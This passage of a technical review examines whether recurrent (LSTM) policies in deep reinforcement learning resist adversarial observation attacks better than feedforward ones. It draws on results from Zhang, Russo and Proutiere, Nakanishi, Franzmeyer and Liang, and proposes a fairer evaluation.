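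NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and some defences are easy to find. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, and the attacker can act only in two corner regions. The attacker used false observations to lure an unprepared agent into lava repeatedly, which cut its return from 3 to −100. A better policy took the agent between the two regions and kept the full return of 3. The agent did not need to detect false observations because it never entered the regions where the attacker could send them.

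Attacking is much easier than defending. McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker can compute the most damaging attack on a fixed memoryless policy in polynomial time. If the attacker can also alter rewards, the result holds under the same condition on rewards. They extend this to agents with finite memory by having the attacker treat the pair (s, m) as the state of its MDP, where s is the true state and m is what the agent currently remembers. The attacker needs only the part of the history that still influences the agent. In the two-stage game, for example, m is the agent's first action, which distinguishes the two ways of reaching state 2.

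Computing the best attack exactly takes time polynomial in the size of the agent's policy when the policy is written as a table with one entry for every possible memory. If the agent remembers its last k observations and there are ten possible observations, the table has 10ᵏ entries, so an exact attack quickly becomes slow to compute as k grows. An LSTM's memory is a vector of real numbers, so its policy can't be written as a finite table, and an attacker has to approximate the best attack by training.

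## How much robustness recurrent policies showed in experiments

The guarantees above apply to the best possible policies, which nobody can compute for a walking robot. Researchers train networks instead, and only experiments can show how much memory helps those networks.

Zhang and colleagues provided the main evidence in 2021. Their agents used either an LSTM or a feedforward network, and were trained with or without a learned attacker (ATLA) and with or without a smoothness penalty. The team tested only six of the eight possible combinations, so it is hard to know how much of the best result is due to memory.

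### The agents and the attacks

All agents learned with PPO on the four robot tasks, with the attacker limits given earlier. The feedforward policies had two hidden layers of 64 units in place of the recurrent policies' single LSTM layer.

Reinforcement learning gives very different results from one run to the next, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting. They attacked all 21 with random noise, the critic attack, the action-difference attack and Robust Sarsa, and ranked the agents by the lowest reward that each received. They then reported results only for the median agent, which also had to face the learned attack. The full set contained six kinds of attack:

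- Random noise shifts each observed number by a random amount within the limit.
- The critic attack looks for the observation that the agent's own value estimate rates lowest.
- The maximal action difference attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most.
- Robust Sarsa first trains a separate estimate of how good each action is, then looks for the observation that leads to the worst action by that estimate.
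- The snooping attack watches the agent for 100 episodes, trains a network to imitate it, and computes false observations that would change the imitator's actions most.
- The learned attack trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against the fixed agent.

For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 versions of the Robust Sarsa estimate and 100 to 200 learned attackers, and kept the most damaging ones. All rewards are averages over 50 episodes. Each entry in the table gives the reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the most damaging attack.

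| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, feedforward | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| ATLA, feedforward | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty), feedforward | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
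| ATLA with smoothness penalty, LSTM | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

### What each change added

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of a single change on the best-attack reward:

| Change | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM in place of feedforward, ordinary PPO | +148 | +173 | −226 | +359 |
| LSTM in place of feedforward, ATLA | +248 | +1,006 | +315 | +683 |
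| ATLA in place of ordinary PPO, feedforward | +340 | +1,127 | +2,830 | +905 |
| ATLA in place of ordinary PPO, LSTM | +440 | +1,960 | +3,371 | +1,229 |
| Smoothness penalty added to ordinary PPO, feedforward | +440 | +1,822 | +3,688 | +3,383 |
| Smoothness penalty added to ATLA, LSTM | +548 | +20 | +2,321 | +3,049 |

Memory did little to protect agents that had trained without an attacker. It helped slightly on three tasks and hurt on HalfCheetah, and on Ant the reward stayed negative. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an LSTM does not make an agent robust unless the agent is also trained to be robust. This is to be expected, since using memory adds little reward when the observations in training are true.

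With ATLA, the LSTM agents did better than the feedforward ones on all four tasks. ATLA also raised the best-attack reward more for LSTM agents than for feedforward agents on each task, by 100 to 833 points. Training under attack and memory therefore seem to reinforce each other.

Memory still contributed less than adversarial training did. On each task, switching to an LSTM under ATLA added fewer points than ATLA had added to the feedforward agent. The gap was small on Hopper and Walker2d but large on HalfCheetah, where ATLA added 2,830 points and memory added 315. The attacker used in training also had to be strong. Feedforward agents trained against the critic attack scored 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, less than agents trained without an attacker.

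The effect of the smoothness penalty varied most. On Ant, it raised the reward under attack of the ATLA agent with an LSTM from 716 to 3,765, so with only memory and adversarial training the agent performed very poorly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the observation, since the attacker can shift 111 numbers at once and has many ways to cause an error in a network with so many inputs. On Walker2d, the penalty added only 20 points, perhaps because the agent already kept most of its normal reward under attack.

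The LSTM agent trained with ATLA but no smoothness penalty outscored the feedforward agent trained with the penalty but no ATLA by 148 points on Hopper and 311 on Walker2d. It scored 543 points lower on HalfCheetah and 1,795 lower on Ant, the two tasks where the attacker could make the largest changes to observations. Memory may be less useful against large errors, but four tasks are too few to tell, especially as they differ in many other ways.

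### The two missing agents

The agent with an LSTM, ATLA and the smoothness penalty did best under attack on every task, beating the feedforward SA-PPO agent by 331 to 1,778 points. This lead could come from memory, ATLA or both, because the SA-PPO agent had neither. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to test a feedforward agent with both ATLA and the smoothness penalty, or an LSTM agent with the penalty but not ATLA.

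The experiments did not include a feedforward agent trained with both SA-PPO and ATLA, and its score could considerably change the estimate of how much improvement comes from memory. On Ant, SA-PPO scored 2,511 and the top agent 3,765, a difference of 1,254 points. Memory would account for all of that difference if adding ATLA to SA-PPO had no effect, but for only 265 points if it raised the score to 3,500.

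The penalties also differed between the two agents. Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation for SA-PPO, but this takes a lot of computation for an LSTM, so they used a gradient search for the recurrent agents. On Hopper, they set the penalty weight κ to 0.3 for the recurrent agent and 0.03 for SA-PPO. The two methods measure smoothness differently, so these weights aren't directly comparable, and it is unclear which agent was regularized more strongly for smoothness.

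### Reward lost and reward kept

The LSTM agents trained with ATLA also earned more than their feedforward counterparts when nobody attacked them, by between 349 and 928 points. Some of their lead under attack may simply reflect better walking. One way to allow for this is to divide the best-attack reward by the reward without an attack:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
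| ATLA, feedforward | 38% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| ATLA, LSTM | 35% | 82% | 43% | 13% |
| SA-PPO, feedforward | 29% | 65% | 83% | 59% |
| ATLA with smoothness penalty, LSTM | 54% | 84% | 78% | 70% |

By this measure, the benefit of memory under ATLA is modest, and there is none on Hopper. Memory looks even less helpful when measured by points lost. Under attack, the LSTM agent lost 2,263 points on Hopper, while the feedforward agent lost 1,583. On HalfCheetah and Ant, both agents lost almost the same number of points. The LSTM agent lost clearly fewer points only on Walker2d, 701 against 925.

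The share of reward an agent keeps can also mislead, because an agent with a low normal reward has less to lose. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO kept 83% of its normal reward and the top agent only 78%, yet the top agent finished 1,778 points ahead because its normal reward was so much higher. Anyone who deploys a robot presumably cares about both rewards in the first table, and the LSTM agents with ATLA beat the feedforward ones on both in every task.

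It may also be wrong to treat the higher reward without an attack as unrelated to robustness. Under ordinary training, LSTM agents walked no better than feedforward agents, and on Walker2d and HalfCheetah they walked much worse. The advantage appeared only after training under attack. ATLA changed the reward without an attack as follows:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
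| Feedforward | −608 | −1,334 | −1,700 | −793 |
| LSTM | +427 | +1,135 | +157 | −84 |

Training against attacks made the feedforward agents perform worse on every task when nobody was attacking, but it hardly affected the LSTM agents' performance in that case. Memory could explain the difference. A memoryless agent has to respond to a given observation in the same way whether or not an attacker sent it, so if it learns to be cautious, it stays cautious even when every observation is true. An agent with memory can in principle infer from its recent history whether someone is falsifying its observations, and stop being cautious if nobody is.

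Another possible explanation is training time. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues trained the ATLA agents for 5 million simulator steps and the ordinary agents for 2 million. If LSTMs learn more slowly, the ordinary LSTM agents may not have finished learning, as the low reward of 2,785 on Walker2d suggests. On Ant, however, every agent trained for 10 million steps, and ATLA training still lowered the feedforward agent's reward by 793 points and the LSTM agent's by 84. This makes the first explanation more plausible, though it rests on one feedforward and one LSTM agent for each kind of training.

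In the Freeway game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved, the ideal agent keeps 95% of its normal value under attack if both sides have memory, and 89% if neither does. This gain of six percentage points is about as large as the trained LSTM agents' gains, but it starts from a much higher level. Much of the robots' loss probably came from imperfect training or from an attacker that was allowed to do more, rather than from a lack of information that memory could have supplied.

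### Differences between single agents

Under its worst attack on HalfCheetah, the feedforward ATLA agent averaged 2,170 points with a standard deviation of 2,097, so it ran well in some episodes and failed completely in others. The LSTM agent's lead of 315 points could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 360 with 50 episodes per agent, assuming independent episodes. On the other three tasks, the LSTM agent's lead is about five standard errors or more.

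These standard errors cover only the variation between episodes of the same two agents, so they don't indicate how two other agents trained with the same settings would compare. Choosing the median of 21 agents protects against reporting a lucky run, but it doesn't show how widely the 21 differ. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the agents before applying the learned attack, so the median agent in that ranking might not be the median under the learned attack.

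Their record of the top agents during training shows how unstable robustness can be. They tested each agent with Robust Sarsa after every fifth of its training:

| Task | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |

On Hopper, the agent's reward under this attack fell by 937 points over the last fifth of training. That is nearly four times the 248 points by which the ATLA agent with an LSTM beat the feedforward one. On Walker2d, the reward under attack fell by about 1,000 points between two checkpoints and then rose by 1,800. If an agent's robustness depends this much on when its training stops, a difference of a few hundred points between two agents is weak evidence about their architecture.

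The LSTM won on all four tasks, which favours memory. If architecture made no difference, the LSTM would have an even chance of winning each task, and would win all four with a probability of 1 in 16. This is suggestive, but researchers usually require stronger evidence.

The LSTM agents differed from the feedforward ones in more than memory. An LSTM layer has four sets of weights instead of the usual one, and each set takes the previous hidden state as well as the new input. On Hopper, the layer sizes imply about 34,000 weights for the recurrent policy and 5,100 for the feedforward one. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the learning rates separately. On Ant, for example, the recurrent policy's learning rate was six times the feedforward policy's. In ATLA, the two kinds of agent trained against attackers with different settings.

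Extra weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) reports earlier work finding that larger networks can be less robust. Researchers could test this by training an LSTM agent in the same way but resetting its hidden state at every step. The agent would keep all its weights but lose its memory, so any robustness it still had would come from something other than memory.

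### Recurrent Q-networks on two small tasks

Russo and Proutiere had compared recurrent and feedforward agents two years earlier, on tasks far simpler than walking. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In Cartpole, a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. Both tasks have discrete actions.

The feedforward agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate each action's value from the current observation and take the action with the highest estimate. The recurrent agents were deep recurrent Q-networks (DRQN), which replace one of the layers with an LSTM. Russo and Proutiere trained all the agents without an attacker until they came within 5% of a reference score, which took about 40,000 simulator steps on MountainCar and 22,000 on Cartpole.

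Russo and Proutiere then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that could change observations by at most ε = 0.05, and compared its effect with that of a gradient attack. They tested larger and smaller limits by rescaling the trained attacker's output. The DRQN agents lost less reward than the DQN agents on both tasks, and Russo and Proutiere concluded that policies with memory seem to be more robust in general. They plotted the losses but gave no exact figures for DRQN.

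This broad conclusion is based on only two recurrent agents. Russo and Proutiere trained three DQN policies for each task but only one DRQN policy. They ran each policy for hundreds of episodes with different random seeds, so the average for each policy is precise, but a second DRQN policy might have behaved quite differently. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting and picked the median one because training runs differ so much.

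The two teams also disagree about whether memory helps an agent that has never trained under attack. Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit, while Russo and Proutiere found enough benefit to recommend it. Attack strength may explain the difference. Russo and Proutiere describe training one attacker per task against one of the policies, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained over a hundred attackers against each agent they reported and kept the strongest. An LSTM that has learned to rely a little on past observations could partly resist a moderate attack and still fail against the strongest of a hundred attackers. This explanation is a guess, because the tasks and learning algorithms also differ.

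Russo and Proutiere's attacker worked about as well on other feedforward policies as on the policy it had trained against. It is less certain that attacks transfer equally well from a feedforward network to a recurrent one. If they don't, and the attacker trained against a DQN policy, that could also make the DQN results look worse.

### Later comparisons

A later survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, describes recurrent architectures as more resilient because they use a sequence of observations, which limits the effect of a disturbance in any one of them. It cites two papers for this. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues measured rewards and did not test this mechanism. The 2007 paper by Daan Wierstra and colleagues, on solving POMDPs with recurrent networks, appeared ten years before the first attacks on neural policies. In most of the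 attacks described here, the attacker alters every observation, so the agent has no clean ones to use.

The survey also covers transformers, which process a sequence by letting each element draw directly on all the others. In image recognition, transformers were no more resistant to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks, though they performed better when the kind of image changed. That comparison used single images, with no earlier observations to draw on, so we can infer little from it about a transformer policy that can use them.

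Nakanishi and colleagues retested several of the defences in 2025 against a wider range of attacks. They trained some attackers with PPO, as in 2021, and others with the off-policy algorithm SAC. They also used a newer attack, in which the attacker first chooses how to change the agent's action and then computes an observation that causes this change. Like Zhang and colleagues, they reported results for the median agent.

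A later study took Zhang and colleagues' best 2021 agent, which combined an LSTM, ATLA and the smoothness penalty, and retrained it on three tasks. The retrained agent's lowest reward under any attack was 1,806 on Hopper, close to the original 1,772, but it fell from 4,806 to 3,504 on HalfCheetah and from 3,765 to 2,408 on Ant. On Walker2d, the study left out the penalty and got 2,359, compared with 3,219 for the original agent without the penalty. The newer attacks account for part of the decline. But the most damaging attacker on HalfCheetah was of the 2021 type, so the original score there may have been partly due to a good run or a weaker search for attackers.

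Nakanishi and colleagues also trained one of the two agents missing from the 2021 comparison, an LSTM agent with the smoothness penalty and no ATLA. This is the agent whose unexpected robustness they put down to its LSTM. Their figures allow a rough test of that suggestion:

| Task | Feedforward with penalty (2021), lowest reward | LSTM with penalty (2025), attacker of the 2021 type | LSTM with penalty (2025), lowest reward under any attack |
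|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 1,528 | 1,528 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 4,101 | 281 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,839 | 2,839 |
| Ant | 2,511 | 3,196 | 3,196 |

The LSTM agent did better on three tasks and slightly worse on HalfCheetah against the type of attacker used in 2021. This agrees with the suggestion, but the comparison is not controlled, because Nakanishi and colleagues tuned the penalty themselves and trained for 5 million steps on the first three tasks, while the 2021 agents trained for 2 million.

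On Walker2d, the LSTM agent looked extremely robust until it faced attackers trained with SAC, which cut its reward from about 4,300 to below 300. Any best-attack reward overstates robustness if the search for attacks missed a stronger one. The 2021 feedforward agent was never tested against these attackers, so it might have collapsed in the same way.

One memoryless PPO agent withstood the attacks on Walker2d and Hopper. Nakanishi and colleagues trained it without an LSTM, using worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR). In this method, the agent learns a second value function that estimates its return under the worst attack, and tries to keep that value high as well. WocaR needs no separate attacker during training. The agent's lowest reward on Walker2d was 3,791, compared with 2,359 for the best recurrent PPO agent. On Hopper it scored 1,575 and the best recurrent agent 1,806,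 a gap much smaller than the variation between episodes. But it did far worse than the best recurrent agent on HalfCheetah, with 1,566 against 3,504, and on Ant, with −637 against 3,196.

So a PPO agent can be robust on Walker2d without memory, at least against these attacks. On Ant, the recurrent agents had a large advantage, but they also used a different defence, and the earlier results suggest that the defence matters more than memory on that task.

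The same experiments included an agent similar to the other missing one, a feedforward PPO agent with both ATLA and the smoothness penalty. Nakanishi and colleagues alternated between training feedforward SAC agents and a PPO attacker, and they added the penalty on HalfCheetah and Ant. These agents scored 1,823 on HalfCheetah and −354 on Ant, slightly below the 2,026 and 68 of SAC agents with the penalty alone. Training against a learned attacker therefore didn't help memoryless agents that already had the smoothness penalty. If the same held for PPO, memory would account for more of the top agent's lead in 2021.

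For recurrent PPO agents with the penalty, adding ATLA raised the lowest reward on HalfCheetah from 2,839 to 3,504 and on Hopper from 1,528 to 1,806, but lowered it on Ant from 3,196 to 2,408. Memory may therefore help an agent benefit from training against a learned attacker on some tasks. Nakanishi and colleagues instead attribute the weak SAC results to the difficulty of keeping the agent and the attacker improving at the same speed.

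## Whether the advantage survives attacks built for agents with memory

The best-attack rewards in the last section depend on how thoroughly researchers searched for attacks. Strong attacks are harder to find against an LSTM than against a feedforward network, so an LSTM agent might do better under attack only because researchers missed more of its weaknesses.

### What the attacker has to keep track of

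An attacker gains nothing by remembering past steps when the agent is memoryless. The attacker that McMahan and colleagues describe discards the state, observation, action and reward at the end of every step.

An LSTM agent can respond to the same report in different ways, depending on its hidden state h and cell state c. Each report influences the current action and also changes h and c, which influence every later action. The attacker therefore has to plan over (s, h, c) instead of s alone. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained, h and c hold 64 numbers each, so on Hopper the state the attacker plans over grows from 11 numbers to 139.

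As with the finite memories described earlier, the best attack is then a fixed rule that maps (s, h, c) to reports. An attacker that knows only the current s generally can't follow this rule.

An attacker with a copy of the network can work out h and c exactly without breaking into the agent. The network's only inputs are the reports, which the attacker chose, and its memory update is deterministic, so feeding the same reports to the copy produces the same hidden state. An attacker without a copy has to work out by trial and error how the agent's memory behaves.

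When Zhang and colleagues attacked LSTM agents, they gave the attacker its own LSTM "to ensure the adversary is powerful enough". In principle, this attacker can learn to store whatever still matters about its past reports. But it has to learn both how the agent's memory works and how to exploit the agent from the same rewards, while the attacker of a feedforward agent only has to learn how to exploit it. They did not compare this attacker with a memoryless one, or with one that receives the agent's LSTM state (h and c) directly, so it is unclear how close it came to the best attack.

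### How a false reading can outlast the attack

A feedforward agent acts normally again as soon as it receives a true observation, although its body may already be in a bad position. An LSTM agent may keep acting abnormally because the false observation also changed its cell state. If that observation shifts one coordinate of the cell state by δ and the forget gate then stays at f, a shift of fᵏδ remains after k steps. A network that retains useful information for a long time can therefore retain errors for just as long.

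The attackers in the robot experiments alter every report, so they can also let errors pile up. If each report adds another δ, the total approaches

δ + fδ + f²δ + … = δ/(1 − f),

which is 10δ at f = 0.9 and 100δ at f = 0.99. The averaging filter described earlier avoids this by scaling each new reading down by 1 − f. An LSTM has separate forget and input gates, so training can just as well produce a coordinate that adds readings up. Adding up is useful for noticing small contradictions between velocities and angles that build up over many steps, but it also lets an attacker build a large error out of small ones.

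The gates also depend on the reports, so a false report might lower the forget gate and erase something true, or raise the input gate and let in more of the false reading. But true information persists too. An agent that knew its position before the attack began can keep using that knowledge, as in the three-state problem, where remembering the start helped so much.

It is unclear how much this matters for walking robots, because Wang and colleagues tested the lasting effect of a corrupted frame only on other kinds of agent. Researchers could measure the effect by attacking an agent for a few steps and then giving it the true states again. They would also run a copy of the network that received the true states throughout, and count the steps after the attack until both chose the same actions, which would be zero for a feedforward agent.

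### The same agents under different attacks

Zhang and colleagues reported results for each attack separately, and the LSTM helped against some attacks but not others. The clearest case is HalfCheetah with ordinary PPO and no adversarial training. Under the maximal action difference attack, the LSTM agent earned 4,768 and the feedforward agent 1,836. Under Robust Sarsa, they earned 2,899 and 489. Under the learned attack, however, the LSTM agent earned −886, slightly less than the feedforward agent's −660, so testing with only the first two attacks would have overstated how much memory improves robustness.

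The table shows the LSTM agent's reward minus the feedforward agent's under four of the attacks:

| Training and task | Maximal action difference | Snooping | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | +987 | 0 | +17 | +148 |
| PPO, Walker2d | −398 | −500 | −77 | +437 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | +2,932 | +2,451 | +2,410 | −226 |
| PPO, Ant | +2,041 | +55 | +801 | +359 |
| ATLA, Hopper | +1,402 | +1,361 | −762 | +248 |
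| ATLA, Walker2d | +1,367 | +1,145 | −148 | +1,250 |
| ATLA, HalfCheetah | +184 | +739 | +1,288 | −224 |
| ATLA, Ant | +2,012 | +1,593 | +254 | +683 |

(The zero is suspicious. Both Hopper agents have exactly the same average and standard deviation under the snooping attack, which looks like a copying error.)

The three earlier attacks choose false observations for their immediate harm and ignore their effect on the agent's memory. Because an LSTM agent's current action depends partly on earlier observations, a single false one may change that action less. That would explain why these attacks did so little to the LSTM agent on HalfCheetah, and why an attacker that plans further ahead could still ruin its performance. So memory mostly made agents without adversarial training harder to attack.

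With ATLA, more of the advantage survives. Averaged over the four tasks, the LSTM agents led by about 1,240 points under the maximal action difference attack and 1,210 under snooping, but by only 490 under the learned attack and 160 under Robust Sarsa. These averages are rough because the tasks have different reward scales, but the LSTM agents did better under the learned attack on three of the four tasks.

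HalfCheetah is again the exception. When each agent faced its most damaging attack, the LSTM agent earned 315 points more than the feedforward agent, but only because Robust Sarsa hurt the feedforward agent more than the learned attack did. Under the learned attack, the feedforward agent earned 2,709 and the LSTM agent 2,485, a difference of about one standard error, so neither clearly did better.

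### Signs that the learned attack fell short

An optimal attack does at least as much damage as any other attack within the same limits. On Walker2d, the learned attack failed this test against all three LSTM agents:

| LSTM agent on Walker2d | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,259 | 1,523 |
| ATLA | 3,219 | 3,463 |
| ATLA with smoothness penalty | 3,239 | 3,663 |

The first two gaps are within about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance, while the third is larger. Across all the results, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned attack to 4 of the 12 LSTM agents, but to only 1 of the 16 feedforward agents. A split at least this uneven in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence is modest. But it is consistent with attackers learning less well against agents with memory. If they do, the reported worst cases overstate the robustness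 of LSTM agents more than that of feedforward agents.

Walker2d is also the task where the LSTM helped most under ATLA, and where a different LSTM agent's performance later collapsed against attackers trained with SAC. The strongest result for memory under ATLA therefore comes from the task where we have the most reason to distrust the attacks.

### Which policy the DRQN attacker trained on

The recurrent Q-networks (DRQN) that Russo and Proutiere tested had smaller losses under attack, but this may be because attackers trained on a feedforward policy transferred poorly to them. It is unclear whether the attacker used for each task in the main comparison trained on a feedforward policy or on the recurrent one. A figure caption in the appendix covers attackers facing the policy they had trained against and lists DRQN among the policies, which implies that some attacker did train on a recurrent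 network.

Even an attacker trained on the DRQN policy would have been at a disadvantage. Russo and Proutiere define an attack as a fixed function of the current true state, so their attacker could not keep track of what the LSTM had stored. Their conclusion that policies with memory seem more robust is therefore based on attackers without memory. The attacker also trained for only 40,000 steps on each task.

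### Attacks that leave a believable history

An attacker that knows the agent checks its history can make the history look right. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define an attack of this kind. Let ρ be the probability distribution of the agent's whole record of observations and actions when nobody attacks, and ρ_ν the distribution under the attacker ν. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

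KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ d,

where d limits how easily a statistical test could distinguish the two. The attacker chooses each report from the true state and the agent's record so far, so it has a memory of its own. If d = 0, the two distributions are identical, and no test on the record can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack perfect.

In the simplest example, the world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent makes one decision. An attacker that always reports the wrong state cuts the expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees "1" twice as often as "2", the reverse of what it would see without an attack. A perfect attacker, which is undetectable, always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The agent then sees "1" with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, and its expected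 return is 1/6 rather than 0 because the attacker has to tell the truth some of the time to stay undetectable.

For longer tasks, the perfect attack simulates an imaginary robot. The attacker replaces the first observation with its mirror image, which is equally likely as a starting point. It then computes how a robot starting from that false position would respond to the agent's actual actions, and reports those responses as observations. The agent sees a robot that obeys its commands while the real one does something else. The constant lie in the corridor is a simpler version of the same attack. On CartPole, the perfect attack cut the reward from 500 to 30, and a detector flagged 3.1% of attacked episodes, compared with 3.2% of normal ones.

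The perfect attacks relied on being able to shift observations by up to 1, on a scale where the largest normal observation is 1. If false observations must stay within a few hundredths of the true ones, the imaginary robot will usually drift too far from the real one, and a perfect attack may not exist.

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also trained approximate versions, which pay a penalty whenever a report departs from what the previous report and action would predict. With a limit of 0.05, they compared these with ordinary learned attacks:

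| Task | Ordinary attack: detected | Ordinary attack: reward | Illusory attack: detected | Illusory attack: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 76% | −797 | 0% | −524 |
| CartPole | 81% | 9 | 1.5% | 13 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | −1,571 | 0% | −181 |

An attacker that must keep its false observations consistent with the agent's memory often does less damage, especially on HalfCheetah. Memory can therefore help even when the agent never detects an attack. On CartPole, though, this constraint barely reduced the damage.

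The memory in these experiments belonged to the detector, a separate program that added up signs of trouble over an episode. The policies had trained without attacks, and the researchers did not compare recurrent policies with memoryless ones. The detector had also learned only from normal runs, so a better one might catch the approximate attacks. An agent also needs to act safely after an attack is detected. Franzmeyer and colleagues counted the attacker's gain as zero in every episode the detector flagged, as if the agent could always fall back on something safe, but a robot in mid-stride still has to decide where to put its foot after learning that its readings are false.

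### Errors that change slowly

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, link the attacker's errors to each other instead of to the robot's physics. If pₜ is the error at step t, the attacker must satisfy both

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

The attacker can add an error of at most ε in either direction and can change it by at most ε̄ per step. ε̄ is usually set to ε/5, so the attacker needs ten steps to swing from the largest error in one direction to the largest in the other. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the attacker can make that swing in one step, so the limit on change has no effect.

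Slowly changing errors barely cancel when an agent averages its readings. They are also usually hard to expose by comparing reports. Some, such as a constant error in a reported velocity, are easier to expose this way, so an illusory attacker would have to avoid them.

The condition only limits the attacker's options, so the best linked attack cannot be stronger than the best unrestricted one. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked agents trained with WocaR, loosening the condition made the learned attacks weaker, apparently because good attacks were harder to find among more options. This is further evidence that a learned attack can be much weaker than the strongest one allowed.

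Their own defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers. In each round it trains a new agent against a mixture of all the attackers so far, and a new attacker against a mixture of the agents. They prove that this approaches an equilibrium in tasks of fixed length with finitely many actions, which excludes the robots. In one test, the attacker had to keep its error close to the mean of its last ten, and the agents earned:

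| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with a stronger attacker | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD agents and their attackers both use a 64-unit LSTM, so a recurrent policy can hold up reasonably well against attackers that have memory and whose false observations are linked over time. But Liang and colleagues took this network from the ATLA agents they compared GRAD with, so GRAD's lead probably comes from how it trains. GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, and the ATLA agents for 2 or 10 million. The team didn't train GRAD without memory, so the table doesn't show what the LSTM adds.

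### What anyone can prove about a recurrent policy

A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can push the reward below a certain number, so with one it would no longer matter whether the search for attacks was thorough enough. For memoryless policies it can be enough to prove, as in Pong, that no permitted false observation changes the action in any state the agent visits.

This isn't enough for an LSTM, because a false report can leave the current action unchanged and still alter the hidden state, which may change an action fifty steps later. A proof therefore has to cover every combination of past errors. Convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for LSTMs and tends to give loose bounds. For example, a cell coordinate with a forget gate of 0.9 that gains 0.1 per step settles at 1. If the attacker can shift both numbers by up to 0.05 in either direction, bounding the two shifts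 separately gives a range of 1/3 to 3 for where the coordinate settles. The attacker may be unable to reach either extreme, because the same report determines both shifts. Proofs are easier for frame stacks, since the tools for feedforward networks still apply.

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it, so that small changes by the attacker get lost in the noise. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the squared lengths of the attacker's changes over a whole run add up to at most B². Then the KL divergence between normal and attacked runs is at most B²/(2σ²), and their total variation distance at most B/(2σ). If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the attack lowers its expected value by at most

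R · B/(2σ).

This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it also holds for LSTMs and against attackers with memory. The drawback is how much noise the defense can require. On Hopper, an attacker that shifts all 11 numbers by 0.075 for 1,000 steps has B ≈ 7.9. To keep the loss below half of R, the noise σ would also have to be about 7.9, roughly a hundred times the attacker's limit. No robot could walk with that much noise. The bound is more useful against attackers that can act only briefly. Memory could help there, because an agent that averages its readings can tolerate more of the protective noise.

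Franzmeyer and colleagues found that smoothing improved performance under ordinary attacks by 61% on average at a limit of 0.05, but by only 15% at 0.2. ATLA improved performance by 10% and 8%, respectively.

The best attack can be computed exactly for small problems. McMahan and colleagues note that their method for doing so also certifies robustness, since the best attack shows the true worst case. On a 6 × 6 grid, an agent with eight memory states gives the attacker an MDP with only 288 states, which a laptop can solve. The same calculation would show whether the eight-state controller from the gridworld keeps its near-perfect reward against an attacker that adapts to it. The calculation is infeasible for an LSTM, because even 64 units that could only be on or off would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ memory states.

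### An evaluation that would settle the question

To find out whether recurrent policies are more robust or only harder to attack, researchers would have to remove the attacker's handicap. They could train LSTM and feedforward agents with the same algorithm and the same defences, and then:

1. Give the attacker of each LSTM agent the true state together with h and c. A feedforward attacker is then enough for both kinds of agent.
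2. Train attackers with both PPO and SAC, with and without a limit on how fast the errors change, and plot the lowest reward found against the number of attackers tried. The search should go on until the curves for both kinds of agent are flat.
3. Attack every trained agent, and not just the median one.

If the LSTM agents lose their lead once the attacker can read their memory, then memory was mainly making their weaknesses harder to find. If they keep their lead, the case that they are robust becomes much stronger, though even steady performance under these attacks wouldn't prove it.

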